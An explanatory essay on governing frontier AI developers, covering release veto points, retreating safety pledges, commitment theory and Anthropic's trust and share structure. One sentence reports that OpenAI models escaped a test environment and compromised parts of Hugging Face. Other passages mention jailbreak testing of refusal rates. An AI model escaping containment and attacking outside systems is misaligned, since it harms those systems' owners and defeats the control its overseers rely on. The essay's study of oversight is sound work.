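# Who Should Govern the Institutions That Constrain Future AI Systems, and Can They Be Trusted?

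## What does it mean to constrain a future AI system, and who can do it?

AI governance is the set of rules and organisations that shape how people build, release and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns *frontier developers*, the few companies that train the most capable AI models of their time, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. A *constraining institution* is a body or standing set of rules that can stop, change or punish what such a developer or its systems do. An *overseer* is any person or body whose task is to check a developer, such as a trustee, director, auditor, regulator or citizens' assembly. The people who write rules for AI today may not be the ones who apply them to later, more capable systems. Their successors can keep, change or drop the rules, so the design of the institutions may matter more than the character of whoever runs a company or government in 2026.

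### Who can say no to a release

In August 2026 OpenAI slowed development of its new model Astra to work on safeguards, because after internal tests it could not rule out that the model had "critical" skill at cyberattack, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Further tests confirmed that it did. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that, with the right tools, the model can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems, with nobody guiding each step. OpenAI still judged its new safeguards sufficient and launched the model on September 3, starting with a limited set of organisations, as Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) describes.

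Quite a few people could have hindered that launch, with very different powers. The staff who train a model and write the rules for its behaviour usually see a problem first, but at OpenAI their only formal power is to advise. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, its rulebook for dangerous capabilities, an internal advisory group recommends safeguards and the company's leadership approves or rejects them. Staff also have informal power. Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* that OpenAI held back a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, in late September after its researchers voiced concerns. Staff can also resign. Several senior safety people had left OpenAI by August, and Andrew Freedman of the non-profit Fathom argued in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) that more researchers would have left if the company had not paused some of its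 work. But staff who resign lose their influence inside the company, which can replace them with people who object less.

The leadership's power to approve or reject makes the chief executive, in practice, a *veto point*, a person or body whose consent a decision needs before it can take effect. The board of directors is another veto point. Fortune (2025) reported that its four-member Safety and Security Committee, chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter, can halt a release it finds unsafe. But according to OpenAI's description of the committee's role, company leadership briefs it on a model's safety tests, so the committee can use its veto well only if those briefings are accurate and complete. How directors get their seats depends on a company's legal form, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have unusual ones.

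Outside auditors have less formal power than the board, but they need not rely entirely on what management tells them. In November 2026 four research groups (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began work inside OpenAI under an arrangement described in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Their task is to evaluate the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models, meaning how far the models pursue the goals their developers intend. Evaluating a model does not give an assessor the power to block its release, so an assessor's influence comes from what it finds and can publish.

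A public regulator could in principle ban an AI system, but the United States has so far avoided giving one a standing power to do so. In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which provides for government review of advanced models. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) notes that the review is voluntary and takes up to 30 days, and that the order expressly creates no licensing requirement. Yet in the same month, government restrictions led Anthropic to withdraw two released models. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that on June 12 the Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to provide Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models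 off for everyone. The government lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 after 18 days. Meanwhile, OpenAI had limited another model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved customers at the government's request, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026).

Courts can overrule regulators as well as companies, but only after someone sues. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued on June 23, arguing that the Commerce Department had exceeded its authority under any statute. A commentary in Just Security predicts that judges would quickly block a permit system for AI models if it had no plausible basis in statute. Lawsuits can therefore check the government, but they are slow for a dispute that lasts 18 days.

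Foreign governments can refuse too. The James Madison Institute, a think tank, points out that the Chinese government can veto which AI products people in China use and what those products may output. For Anthropic's customers outside the United States, the foreign government that refused in June was the U.S. government.

Release is a convenient example because it has a date and a visible outcome, but other decisions matter too. *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI* (Toh, 2026) argues that safeguards must also cover risky uses of advanced models behind closed doors. Two events from 2026 support this argument, and a regulator who waited for a launch would have missed both. In February, Anthropic gave its staff an early version of a model called Claude Mythos Preview after a 24-hour internal review, the first of its kind at the company, and it never put that model on general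 release. In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and compromised parts of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Rules in the model, rules for the developer, rules about change

Discussions of AI safety often fail to distinguish between three levels of rules. At one level, developers constrain the model itself by training it to refuse certain requests and surrounding it with software that monitors for misuse. OpenAI tested Astra with prompts designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, which leaves roughly one in twelve for other safeguards to catch.

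Other rules bind the developer. The Preparedness Framework bars OpenAI from deploying a model of "High" capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it requires safeguards during development too. Governments also write rules for developers. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of several of these, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that future statutes should cover large developers themselves rather than particular models or their uses.

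Other rules determine who may change the rules. The question of who should govern constraining institutions is about these rules, and it is easy to overlook because a rule in force looks the same whether one person can repeal it or nobody can. For example, we can't tell from a model's refusal to write malware today who decides what next year's model will refuse.

OpenAI's framework shows why this matters, because the company it is meant to restrain also edits it. OpenAI had said that it would not release any model that posed more than a "medium risk", but it dropped that rule in April 2025 (Fortune, 2025). In August 2026, while Astra's development was slowed under the framework, the company announced that it was rewriting the document. Neither change proves bad faith. Most of the text dated from 2023, when many of the dangers were hypothetical, and some safety experts praised the 2025 version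 for its clearer risk categories.

In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause training powerful models if their capabilities exceeded its ability to control them. Axios quotes the company as arguing that if one developer paused while others continued without strong protections, the world might end up less safe. The argument is serious, but Anthropic could have raised it when it made the promise, which suggests that the promise was always weaker than it sounded.

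A *credible commitment* is a promise others can rely on because whoever made it would find it hard to break or would lose something by breaking it. A house buyer who pays a non-refundable deposit has made one. A company can behave well without making one. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against a general release of Claude Mythos Preview because it was worried about the model's hacking ability, and gave the model to a small number of partners for defensive work. Anthropic stated explicitly that its own policy had not required this. The decision may well have been right, but a different management could have decided otherwise without breaking any rule.

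*Entrenchment* makes a promise more credible by making the rule behind it harder to change than ordinary rules. A tennis club, for example, might require a two-thirds vote to amend its constitution but only a simple majority to raise membership fees. Executive orders have no such protection. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay on AI and international law, notes that one of Trump's first acts in his second term was to roll back his predecessor's order on AI. The next president could do the same to Order 14409.

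### What it means to trust an institution

Calling an institution trustworthy can mean that it is competent, that it serves the public, or that it will keep doing so when other people run it. In practice, an institution may have some of these qualities and lack others, but people often treat evidence of one as proof of the others.

Even when institutions mean well, their competence is hard to take for granted. In its April report on Mythos Preview, Anthropic admitted that it had found oversights late in its testing that could have led it to underestimate the model's capabilities, and that its assessments relied increasingly on subjective judgment. The government's competence came into question in June, when officials acted on reports of a "jailbreak", a way of getting round a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) maintains that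 the technique revealed only minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but Rasser, who does not presume the company's claims are correct, also found it unclear whether any third party had validated the finding before the government acted.

An institution can be good at its job without serving the public. An essay in Just Security argues that those with the most leverage to regulate AI have the least interest in doing so, which it calls the tragedy of AI governance. Companies gain from deploying increasingly powerful models, and states fear driving innovation abroad. Two concepts help clarify this complaint. *Legitimacy* is the right to decide for others, which is distinct from the ability to decide well. A spectator may know the offside rule better than the referee, but only the referee has the right to stop play.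 *Accountability* is the duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences, as a club treasurer must show the accounts to members who can vote her out.

An elected government has a better claim than a company to decide which risks the public should run, but it can be less open about how it decides. OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework, while the White House kept its own framework for reviewing models to itself. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit by the organisation Protect Democracy to obtain information about it. In mid-October the framework was still unpublished, and *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders could not tell which models it covered. Citizens cannot judge officials by a standard they have not seen, and any new body set up to oversee those officials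 would need oversight too.

Lasting trust is the hardest kind to earn because the evidence for it lies in the future. For now, we can observe how quickly institutions and policies change when people or circumstances do. In August 2026, TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) relayed a report that the company had spread that team's work across other groups, though OpenAI denies that it disbanded the team. Government policy, by contrast, moved toward more oversight. Trump set out on his first day in office to free AI from government constraints, but 15 months later his White House was preparing to act as gatekeeper for the most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Even if that change is welcome, a policy that can reverse under one president offers little assurance about what the next will do.

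### Too weak to bind, too strong to correct

An institution meant to constrain AI can be too weak to bind anyone, as when companies may skip a review or delete their own pledges. It can also be so strong that nobody can correct it. *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?* (Londono, 2026) warns that the US government's power to sanction AI companies has few clear limits and puts constitutionally protected expression at risk. According to the James Madison Institute, if the White House vets each model before deployment, it could demand concessions in return for approval, because it alone would decide whether the developer can earn revenue from the model. These concessions might serve the public at first and later restrict speech.

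The extreme case is *lock-in*, a state in which values, rules or holders of power can no longer practically be changed, even if they prove wrong. The narrow streets of old towns are a mild example. Everyone agrees they are too narrow, but widening them would mean pulling down the houses.

Reducing one of these two dangers tends to increase the other. Entrenchment and extra veto points stop a future chief executive from scrapping a sound rule, but they also stop a future regulator from fixing a bad one. The effect of a veto also depends on what it applies to. Requiring several bodies to consent to a release makes caution the default, while requiring their consent to any rule change keeps the existing rules in place by default, even if they are lax.

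Rasser argues for a statutory AI security agency. The standard objection is that industry would capture it, making it serve companies instead of the public, or that politicians would use it for their own ends. He answers that both already happen without an agency. In June, by his account, one company's unvalidated claims about another's product led to a worldwide shutdown. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts. A developer and a critic of the June order are thus both asking for a law, which is some evidence that the problem was more the lack of a procedure for using the government's power than the strength of that power.

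Timing also makes AI systems harder to constrain. About half a century ago David Collingridge described a problem that Just Security applies to AI. A technology is easy to control early on, when its harms are unknown, but control has become slow and expensive by the time the harms are clear. He thought keeping decisions flexible or reversible was more promising than trying to foresee every risk. In 2026 there is little time between the early stage and the late one. In April Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers on its own. By September Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, and by the end of that month OpenAI was holding back its successor. AI may also be speeding up the research that produces the next models. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for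 this at compressing two years of progress into one. In April the company judged that Mythos Preview fell short of the threshold, but it was less confident in that judgment than it had been for any earlier model. When officials briefed selected companies on the federal review framework in August, they had still not defined which models counted as state of the art.

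## Why rely on institutions rather than on trustworthy leaders?

Because written rules lag behind the technology, it is tempting to put careful people in charge and trust their judgment instead. The case against depending on them does not assume that anyone now in charge is dishonest. It has five premises:

1. Leaders leave office, and their successors did not make the original promises.
2. Leaders who stay face stronger temptations as the money and power at stake grow.
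3. Outsiders cannot verify a leader's character well enough to rely on it.
4. The contests through which people win and keep power need not favour the trustworthy.
5. Some effects of decisions about AI will outlast any career.

If these claims are true, anyone who wants assurance about how developers and governments will behave in 2040 needs rules and institutions that bind whoever is in charge then.

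Even trustworthy leaders eventually leave, and they are hard to identify in the first place. Some evidence comes from *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, an essay on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its authors, who want a worldwide halt to the race to superintelligence, had between them dealt with the head of every leading AI company by 2025. The essay names Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind as the only one they had seen keep his word consistently, and it calls even that recommendation low-confidence. If people with that much access are unsure, a voter or legislator has little chance of judging better.

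The same authors predict that if Sam Altman tried to shut down OpenAI, the company and its investor Microsoft would resist and might replace him with someone who would keep the money coming in. This is speculation by fierce critics of the industry, but rulers have filtered their subordinates in much the same way. *Constitutions and Commitment* (North and Weingast, 1989) describes how England's Stuart kings openly dismissed chief justices who ruled against them, including Edward Coke and Ranulph Crew. Over time this left the kings with judges who mostly took their side, without the kings having to change any judge's mind.

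### Twenty leaders and one promise

Suppose five companies make the same safety promise, each has four chief executives in succession, and each chief executive keeps it with probability 0.9. The chance that all four leaders of one company keep the promise is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. The chance that all twenty do is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. To raise that chance to 90%, each leader would have to be about 99.5% reliable. It is hard to be that sure of anyone, especially future leaders whose identities we don't yet know.

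The twenty leaders share investors, competitors and governments, so they will tend to keep or break their promises together, but the calculation treats them as independent. Suppose there is a 50% chance of calm times, in which every leader keeps their promises, and a 50% chance of intense commercial pressure, in which each independently does so with probability 0.8. The average leader is still 90% reliable, but the chance that all twenty keep their promises rises to about 51%. Under pressure, that chance is only about 1%, and an average of four leaders fail. Assuming independence therefore understates the overall chance that every leader keeps their promises, and hides the fact that failures would cluster when pressure is greatest.

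How much a single failure matters depends on what was promised. If one company out of five publishes its safety report late, the other four reports are still useful. But if one company releases a model that helps somebody start a pandemic, the other four companies' restraint doesn't prevent the harm. One failure can also cause others, since a company that sees a rival drop its safeguards has more reason to drop its own.

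### Why good intentions are not enough

James Madison (1788), in *The Federalist 51*, wanted a government that could work despite "the defect of better motives". He thought elections were the main control on rulers, but that experience had shown the need for further precautions. He proposed giving each branch of government the power to resist the others and its members a personal motive to use it, so that officials who defend their own power also protect the public. To keep the branches independent, the members of one should have as little say as possible in appointing the members of another, and they should not control one another's pay. He relaxed the rule on appointments for judges, because they need special qualifications and because permanent tenure soon ends any sense of dependence on whoever appointed them.

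OpenAI's internal safety bodies did badly on these tests in 2024. Caputo (2024) points out in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that the chief executive chose the members of the Safety Advisory Group, which advises on dangerous capabilities, after only consulting the board. Members rotated every year and had no protection against removal. Yet the board relied on this group for the information it needed to check the chief executive. Caputo recommends that the board ratify appointments and that the group's work have separate funding.

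Madison's precautions guard against officials with poor motives. Kydland and Prescott's *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) shows that promises can fail even when the official is well-meaning, far-sighted and fully informed. The problem is *time inconsistency*, where the best plan to announce today is no longer the best one to follow once people have acted on it.

Their example is a government that would prefer nobody build on a flood plain and announces that it will never pay for flood defences. People would build elsewhere if they believed this, but they can see that a government that cares about its citizens will protect them once the houses exist. So they build the houses, the army's engineers build the dams, and society ends up with an expensive outcome that nobody would have chosen at the start. A law against building on the plain would have prevented this.

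The mathematics isolates what goes wrong. Let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two periods, x₁ and x₂ what people do in each, and S the welfare of society, which depends on all four. The functions X₁ and X₂ describe how people's choices respond to policy. When the second period arrives, x₁ has already happened, so the government picks the π₂ that satisfies

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ = 0

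A government that could bind itself at the start would instead satisfy

∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂π₂ + ∂S/∂π₂ + ∂X₁/∂π₂ · (∂S/∂x₁ + ∂S/∂x₂ · ∂X₂/∂x₁) = 0

The extra term measures how people's expectations of the later policy change what they do now. A policymaker who decides afresh in the second period leaves it out because x₁ is already fixed. Nothing makes future policymakers consider how people's expectations of their decisions affect behaviour today. Kydland and Prescott stress that a policymaker who leaves the term out is not short-sighted.

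### England's lenders after 1688

A loan to a king has the same structure, because the lender hands over the money first and the king decides later whether to repay. In 1617 James I borrowed nearly £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. After a year he paid the interest, refused to return the principal and demanded a renewal. The lenders got their money back in 1628. A king who wants to borrow again has a reason to repay, but North and Weingast argue that this reason fails when he most needs cash, because a ruler who may lose his throne in a war cares little about whether he can borrow ten years later.

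After the Glorious Revolution of 1688 removed James II, the Crown needed Parliament's consent to change the terms of its loans. Parliament also gained the right to audit spending, and the king could no longer dismiss judges at will. North and Weingast call the settlement self-enforcing because both sides had reasons to keep it. The king knew that Parliament's supporters had dethroned two of his predecessors, and in return for giving up power he got enough tax revenue to fight France. Parliament could not act as arbitrarily as the Crown had, because spending required the cooperation of both and the courts were now independent. Lenders responded, and government debt grew from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697. The interest rate on new long-term loans fell from 14% in the early 1690s to 3% in the 1730s.

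Later historians have disputed this evidence, especially the interest rates. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, find that rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after the revolution, partly because of wars. They also find that Britain's rates were no lower than those of European countries that protected property less well. They conclude that markets don't reward institutional reform in the short run. *Financial Developments in London* cites earlier work by Gregory Clark, who found no significant effect on the real return to capital.

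Stasavage (2002), in *Credible Commitment in Early Modern Europe*, accepts that veto points help on average but denies that they are either necessary or sufficient. Most members of Parliament owned land, and landowners could gain from a default that lowered their taxes. In his account, lenders' place in the Whig party protected them, because the party backed them in exchange for support on religion and foreign policy. In 1710 the rival Tories took over the ministry and then won the House of Commons by a landslide. The constitution had not changed, but different people now held the vetoes, and Bank of England shares fell by 20% in a few months while the government had to pay more to borrow. The following year the government forced holders of its short-term navy debt to accept shares in the new South Sea Company instead.

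Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, defends the revolution's importance on different grounds. Parliament began granting the king taxes for short periods, at first only six months for customs duties, so he had to keep returning for more. Cox measures Parliament's leverage as the share of royal income it could cut off, giving less weight to income that would take longer to stop. This share was about 7% under James II and 69% under William and Mary. Tax receipts, which had drifted down for twenty years before 1685, had roughly tripled by 1700.

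Cox's evidence is stronger than the interest-rate evidence because the change is large and abrupt, though the war with France also drove taxes up. Together with Stasavage's evidence, it suggests that a veto makes a ruler's promise believable if the people who hold it would lose if the promise were broken and control something the ruler will soon need again. The slow fall in interest rates is less encouraging for AI, because lenders seem to have needed decades of experience to trust the new arrangements fully, while AI developers in 2026 release important new models within months of one another.

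### How voluntary pledges have fared

AI companies' voluntary pledges usually give no outsider the kind of veto that Parliament acquired. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, made a series of promises to apply stricter safeguards if a model became capable enough to pose particular dangers. One major promise came due, and Anthropic kept it in May 2025 by activating safeguards against the misuse of its models for chemical and biological weapons, including software that screens what users ask and what the model answers.

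The promise to pause if safeguards could not keep up was never tested in the same way, because Anthropic dropped it in February 2026. In its announcement of the new policy, Anthropic (2026) cites the risk of falling behind less careful rivals, but also says that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not make a strong case that they were safe, but the results did not prove that they were dangerous either. Longer laboratory studies finished only after more powerful models had appeared. Anthropic adds that the federal government had done little about safety, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company to achieve alone.

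Williams and Freund report another justification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. The old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger huge costs or even a pause. They also note that the promise had contained an escape clause that let the company relax its safeguards if rivals did not match them. The clause was narrow in 2023 and broader from the second version on. They disliked the change at first but came to prefer it to a promise that Anthropic would not have kept. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, however, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that many outsiders who follow the matter closely think the company broke its commitments.

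Kydland and Prescott's model fits part of this story. Anthropic had hoped its policy would prompt other developers to adopt similar ones, and within months OpenAI and Google DeepMind did. By 2026 Anthropic had already received that benefit, but the cost of an actual pause still lay ahead. The model doesn't prove that this motivated Anthropic, whose worry about its rivals may also be sincere.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) still commits the company to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that the model is safe. It must also delay if all its relevant competitors can make such a case and it can't yet match them. The policy had reached version 3.4 by July. The chief executive and a designated safety officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the body that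 elects most of Anthropic's directors. Anthropic must publish each change by the day it takes effect, but it doesn't need consent from anyone outside its own structure.

Google and OpenAI have also retreated from prominent pledges. In 2018 Google published AI principles that ruled out building weapons, and in February 2025 it removed the list of uses it would not pursue. Hassabis and James Manyika wrote on the company's blog that there was now a global competition for leadership in AI, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would devote 20% of the computing power it had already secured to a team working on the control of AI systems smarter than people. Less than a year later, both of the team's leaders had left and OpenAI had dissolved the team, saying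 it would integrate the work into its other research. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that the team had never received anything close to the promised share. The pledge included no way for outsiders to measure how much computing power the company provided.

These are well-known cases, so they can't tell us how often companies keep their word in general. But in all three, the same chief executive was in charge when the company made the pledge and when it retreated: Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Sundar Pichai at Google and Altman at OpenAI. The succession arithmetic may therefore understate the problem, because a promise can fail under the same leader if circumstances change enough. Anthropic did keep its promise on the 2025 safeguards, but it says it could implement them at reasonable cost, so this is limited evidence that it would keep a more expensive promise.

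### The case for character

Defenders of character can reply that institutions consist of people too, and that even a carefully drafted rule makes little difference if nobody will enforce it. Madison's scheme works only if officials are willing to use their powers, and he admitted that a head of state with an absolute veto might lack the firmness to use it in ordinary times and might abuse it in extraordinary ones. In 1624 the English Parliament outlawed the sale of monopolies to existing businesses, but the Stuarts found ways around the ban for as long as they could raise money without Parliament. OpenAI's board used its formal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but he was back within days.

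Founders also choose the structure that constrains them. Nobody forced Anthropic to create a trust with power over its board, and a founder who meant to escape control could have designed something weaker that looked just as impressive. Outsiders who can't judge the founder may also struggle to judge the structure. On this view, good character has to come first, because it produces the institutions that later constrain leaders who lack it. England is a partial counterexample, since the king's opponents wrote the settlement of 1688. Governments can similarly impose rules on AI companies, but the people who write those rules need to be trustworthy too.

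The most practical objection is that discretion can work better than rules when a field changes quickly. Kydland and Prescott assume that everyone agrees on the goal and that policymakers know the size and timing of their policies' effects. AI developers know much less. Anthropic's first policy required comprehensive tests every three months. The company found that this pushed teams to test often at the expense of other priorities, so it changed the interval to six months in 2024. It now regards fixed lists of safeguards for future models as too rigid. Discretion can also lead to more caution than the rules require, as when Anthropic chose to withhold Mythos Preview.

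This objection is right about detailed technical rules, which are likely to be wrong within a year or two. It is weaker against rules about who decides, who must see the evidence and who can refuse. Parliament made William III come back for money, but between grants it left him wide discretion, including over how to fight the French. An AI company could likewise let its engineers choose their tests but require an independent body's approval for any weakening of its safety policy.

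The five premises show that character alone is a poor basis for trust over decades, but they don't show that character is unimportant. North and Weingast say that institutions complement reputation by holding rulers to their promises when reputation is too weak to do so.

Suppose again that twenty leaders are each 90% reliable, but that an overseer catches and reverses four out of five lapses. The chance of avoiding any uncorrected lapse rises from 12% to about 67%. With leaders who are 99% reliable, the chance would be about 82% without an overseer and 96% with the same one. The figures with an overseer assume that the overseer is no more likely to fail when the leader does. If the leader picks the overseer, as OpenAI's chief executive picked the Safety Advisory Group in 2024, the two will tend to fail together, and the 67% could fall most of the way back to 12%.

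## Can an AI company bind the people who will run it later?

A chief executive who chooses his own overseers can replace them when they become inconvenient. Founders can prevent this by having someone else choose the directors, who can dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI have both done so. Each is a *public benefit corporation*, a company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose, and each has a separate body with power over who sits on the board. OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive in 2023, but he returned within days. Anthropic's structure took its present form only in November 2026, when the company first sold shares to the public.

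### What a public benefit corporation must do

According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for that sale, the company's directors must balance stockholders' financial interests, the best interests of people whom the company materially affects, and the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

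Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, does not prescribe how much weight directors must give each of these interests. Its statute protects a director's decision if she was informed, had no personal stake in it and chose something that some person of sound judgment would approve. Directors deciding whether to release a model now or test it for another three months could therefore defend either choice in court, as long as they had studied the question.

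Few people can bring such a case anyway. As Anthropic explained in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), only stockholders can elect, remove or sue directors, so the legal form allows directors to consider the public without making them answer to it. Delaware also requires anyone suing over the balancing duty to own at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less. At $74 a share, the middle of the price range in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), $2 million is about 27,000 shares. A pension fund could easily qualify, but someone harmed by a model would qualify only if she were also a substantial investor, though she might have a claim under other laws.

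Investors with that much stock are more likely to complain about too little profit than too little safety. Public benefit status helps directors resist them, and Weinberg and Pau (2026) note in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO* that it gives the company's leaders legal cover. But it does little to make leaders careful if they don't want to be. A company can also give up the status. Since 2020, Delaware has let a public benefit corporation become an ordinary one if the board and a majority of the voting stock approve, unless its charter sets a stricter requirement.

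### Anthropic's two special shares

Anthropic's founders did not think the legal form was enough, so they added the *Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a body with seats for five trustees who are meant to have no financial interest in the company. The trust holds a special share that lets it choose most of the directors. The founders hold another, which outvotes all other stockholders on most other questions. Anthropic has five classes of stock in all:

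| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders and others | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Only on certain limited matters | No |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
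| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |

The trust acquired its power in stages. At first it could elect one of five directors. By the time of the listing, it could appoint and remove four of seven, according to Stokel-Walker's *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Its share has no expiry date but carries no vote on the other matters that stockholders decide. A Wall Street Journal article, published in German by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), describes the trust as able to block major decisions. Judging by the prospectus, it would have to do so through the directors it elects.

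The founders' Class F share is newer. Weinberg and Pau reported in August that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra votes before, and that the aim was to insulate them from outside shareholders. The share decides ordinary stockholder votes, including the election of the three directors whom the trust does not choose. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on how to use the share, its votes follow the split among Class A votes. A proposal favoured by 60% of Class A votes would then pass, so the Class A holders decide when the founders are deadlocked.

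The founders can also keep control after giving away most of their equity. Each owns about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity. Since 846.8 million shares are about 5% of the company, the seven together own roughly 10% of it. After keeping their pledges, they would own roughly 2% and still have 50.1% of the general vote. Owning less would weaken their financial motive to put profit ahead of safety, but it would also reduce what they stood to lose by running the company badly.

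The Class F share disappears once the number of founders remaining in the company that holds it has been below three for 90 days. Five of the seven would have to leave first. If a majority of those remaining decides how to vote, two people could control the share just before it disappears.

Anthropic plans to divide its board afterwards into three groups of similar size, whose members will serve three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Only about a third of the seats will come up for election each year, so a hostile buyer could not replace all the directors at a single annual meeting. The trust will still elect a majority of the directors, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects the trust to run the company from that point.

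Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue*, explains that Nasdaq, where the shares trade, treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" because a single holder, the trust, can elect most of the board. This exempts Anthropic from some rules on independent directors. The company has used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, who is a founder and the chief executive's sister, on the committee that handles board nominations. The trust was meant to give outsiders control of the board, but its majority has let an insider join a committee that would normally consist of independent directors.

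### Who chooses the trustees and who can overrule them

Anthropic's board chose the first five trustees in 2023 after a year-long search. The trustees now elect their own successors for one-year terms. Morley, Berger and Simmerman write in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* that the trustees must consult the company's directors and chief executive before making appointments. All three writers were outside counsel to Anthropic and helped design the trust. They present the short terms as a source of accountability, because each trustee's colleagues regularly reassess her. But short terms make it easy to drop a trustee who causes trouble, since nobody has to dismiss her.

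This is a clear improvement by Madison's standards on OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group of 2024, whose members the chief executive picked. According to Anthropic (2026), trustees hold no equity in the company, and management cannot simply replace them. But trustees can go to work for Anthropic. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, left the trust in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. Nothing suggests that the prospect of that job affected his work as a trustee. Still, a trustee who hopes for a job at Anthropic has a financial interest in the company, even if barred from owning its stock.

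By the end of October only the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organisation, remained from the original five trustees. The other three were the economist Ben Bernanke, the astrophysicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. One seat was vacant. The first group had included Paul Christiano, a prominent researcher on AI alignment, and Mowshowitz says the trust now looks like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. Trustees can hire or consult experts, but a trustee who has to rely on others to interpret a model's test results will find it harder to notice when management has left something out.

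Who can change the trust's powers matters as much as who can join it. In 2023 Morley and colleagues described three ways to change those powers. The trustees and stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect a majority of the board. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. Anthropic called this last option a "failsafe" because it thought an experimental structure was unlikely to be right on the first try. The required supermajority would grow as the trust became more powerful.

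Anthropic did not say how large a majority of stockholders was needed to override its Long-Term Benefit Trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a 2024 blog post, objected that the company had not shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The charter offered some reassurance because, on one reading, in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, the trust's stock would exist forever unless the trust agreed to convert it. In October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found that the charter still required the trust's consent to a conversion and contained no way for stockholders to override it. The post concluded that any override must be in the trust agreement, which was then still secret.

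Later that month Anthropic published the agreement as an exhibit to its prospectus. Mowshowitz concludes from the filing that the founders can overrule the trust if they act together with the employees. Employees hold the Class E stock, which carries votes only on limited matters. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees lose this stock if they join a competitor.

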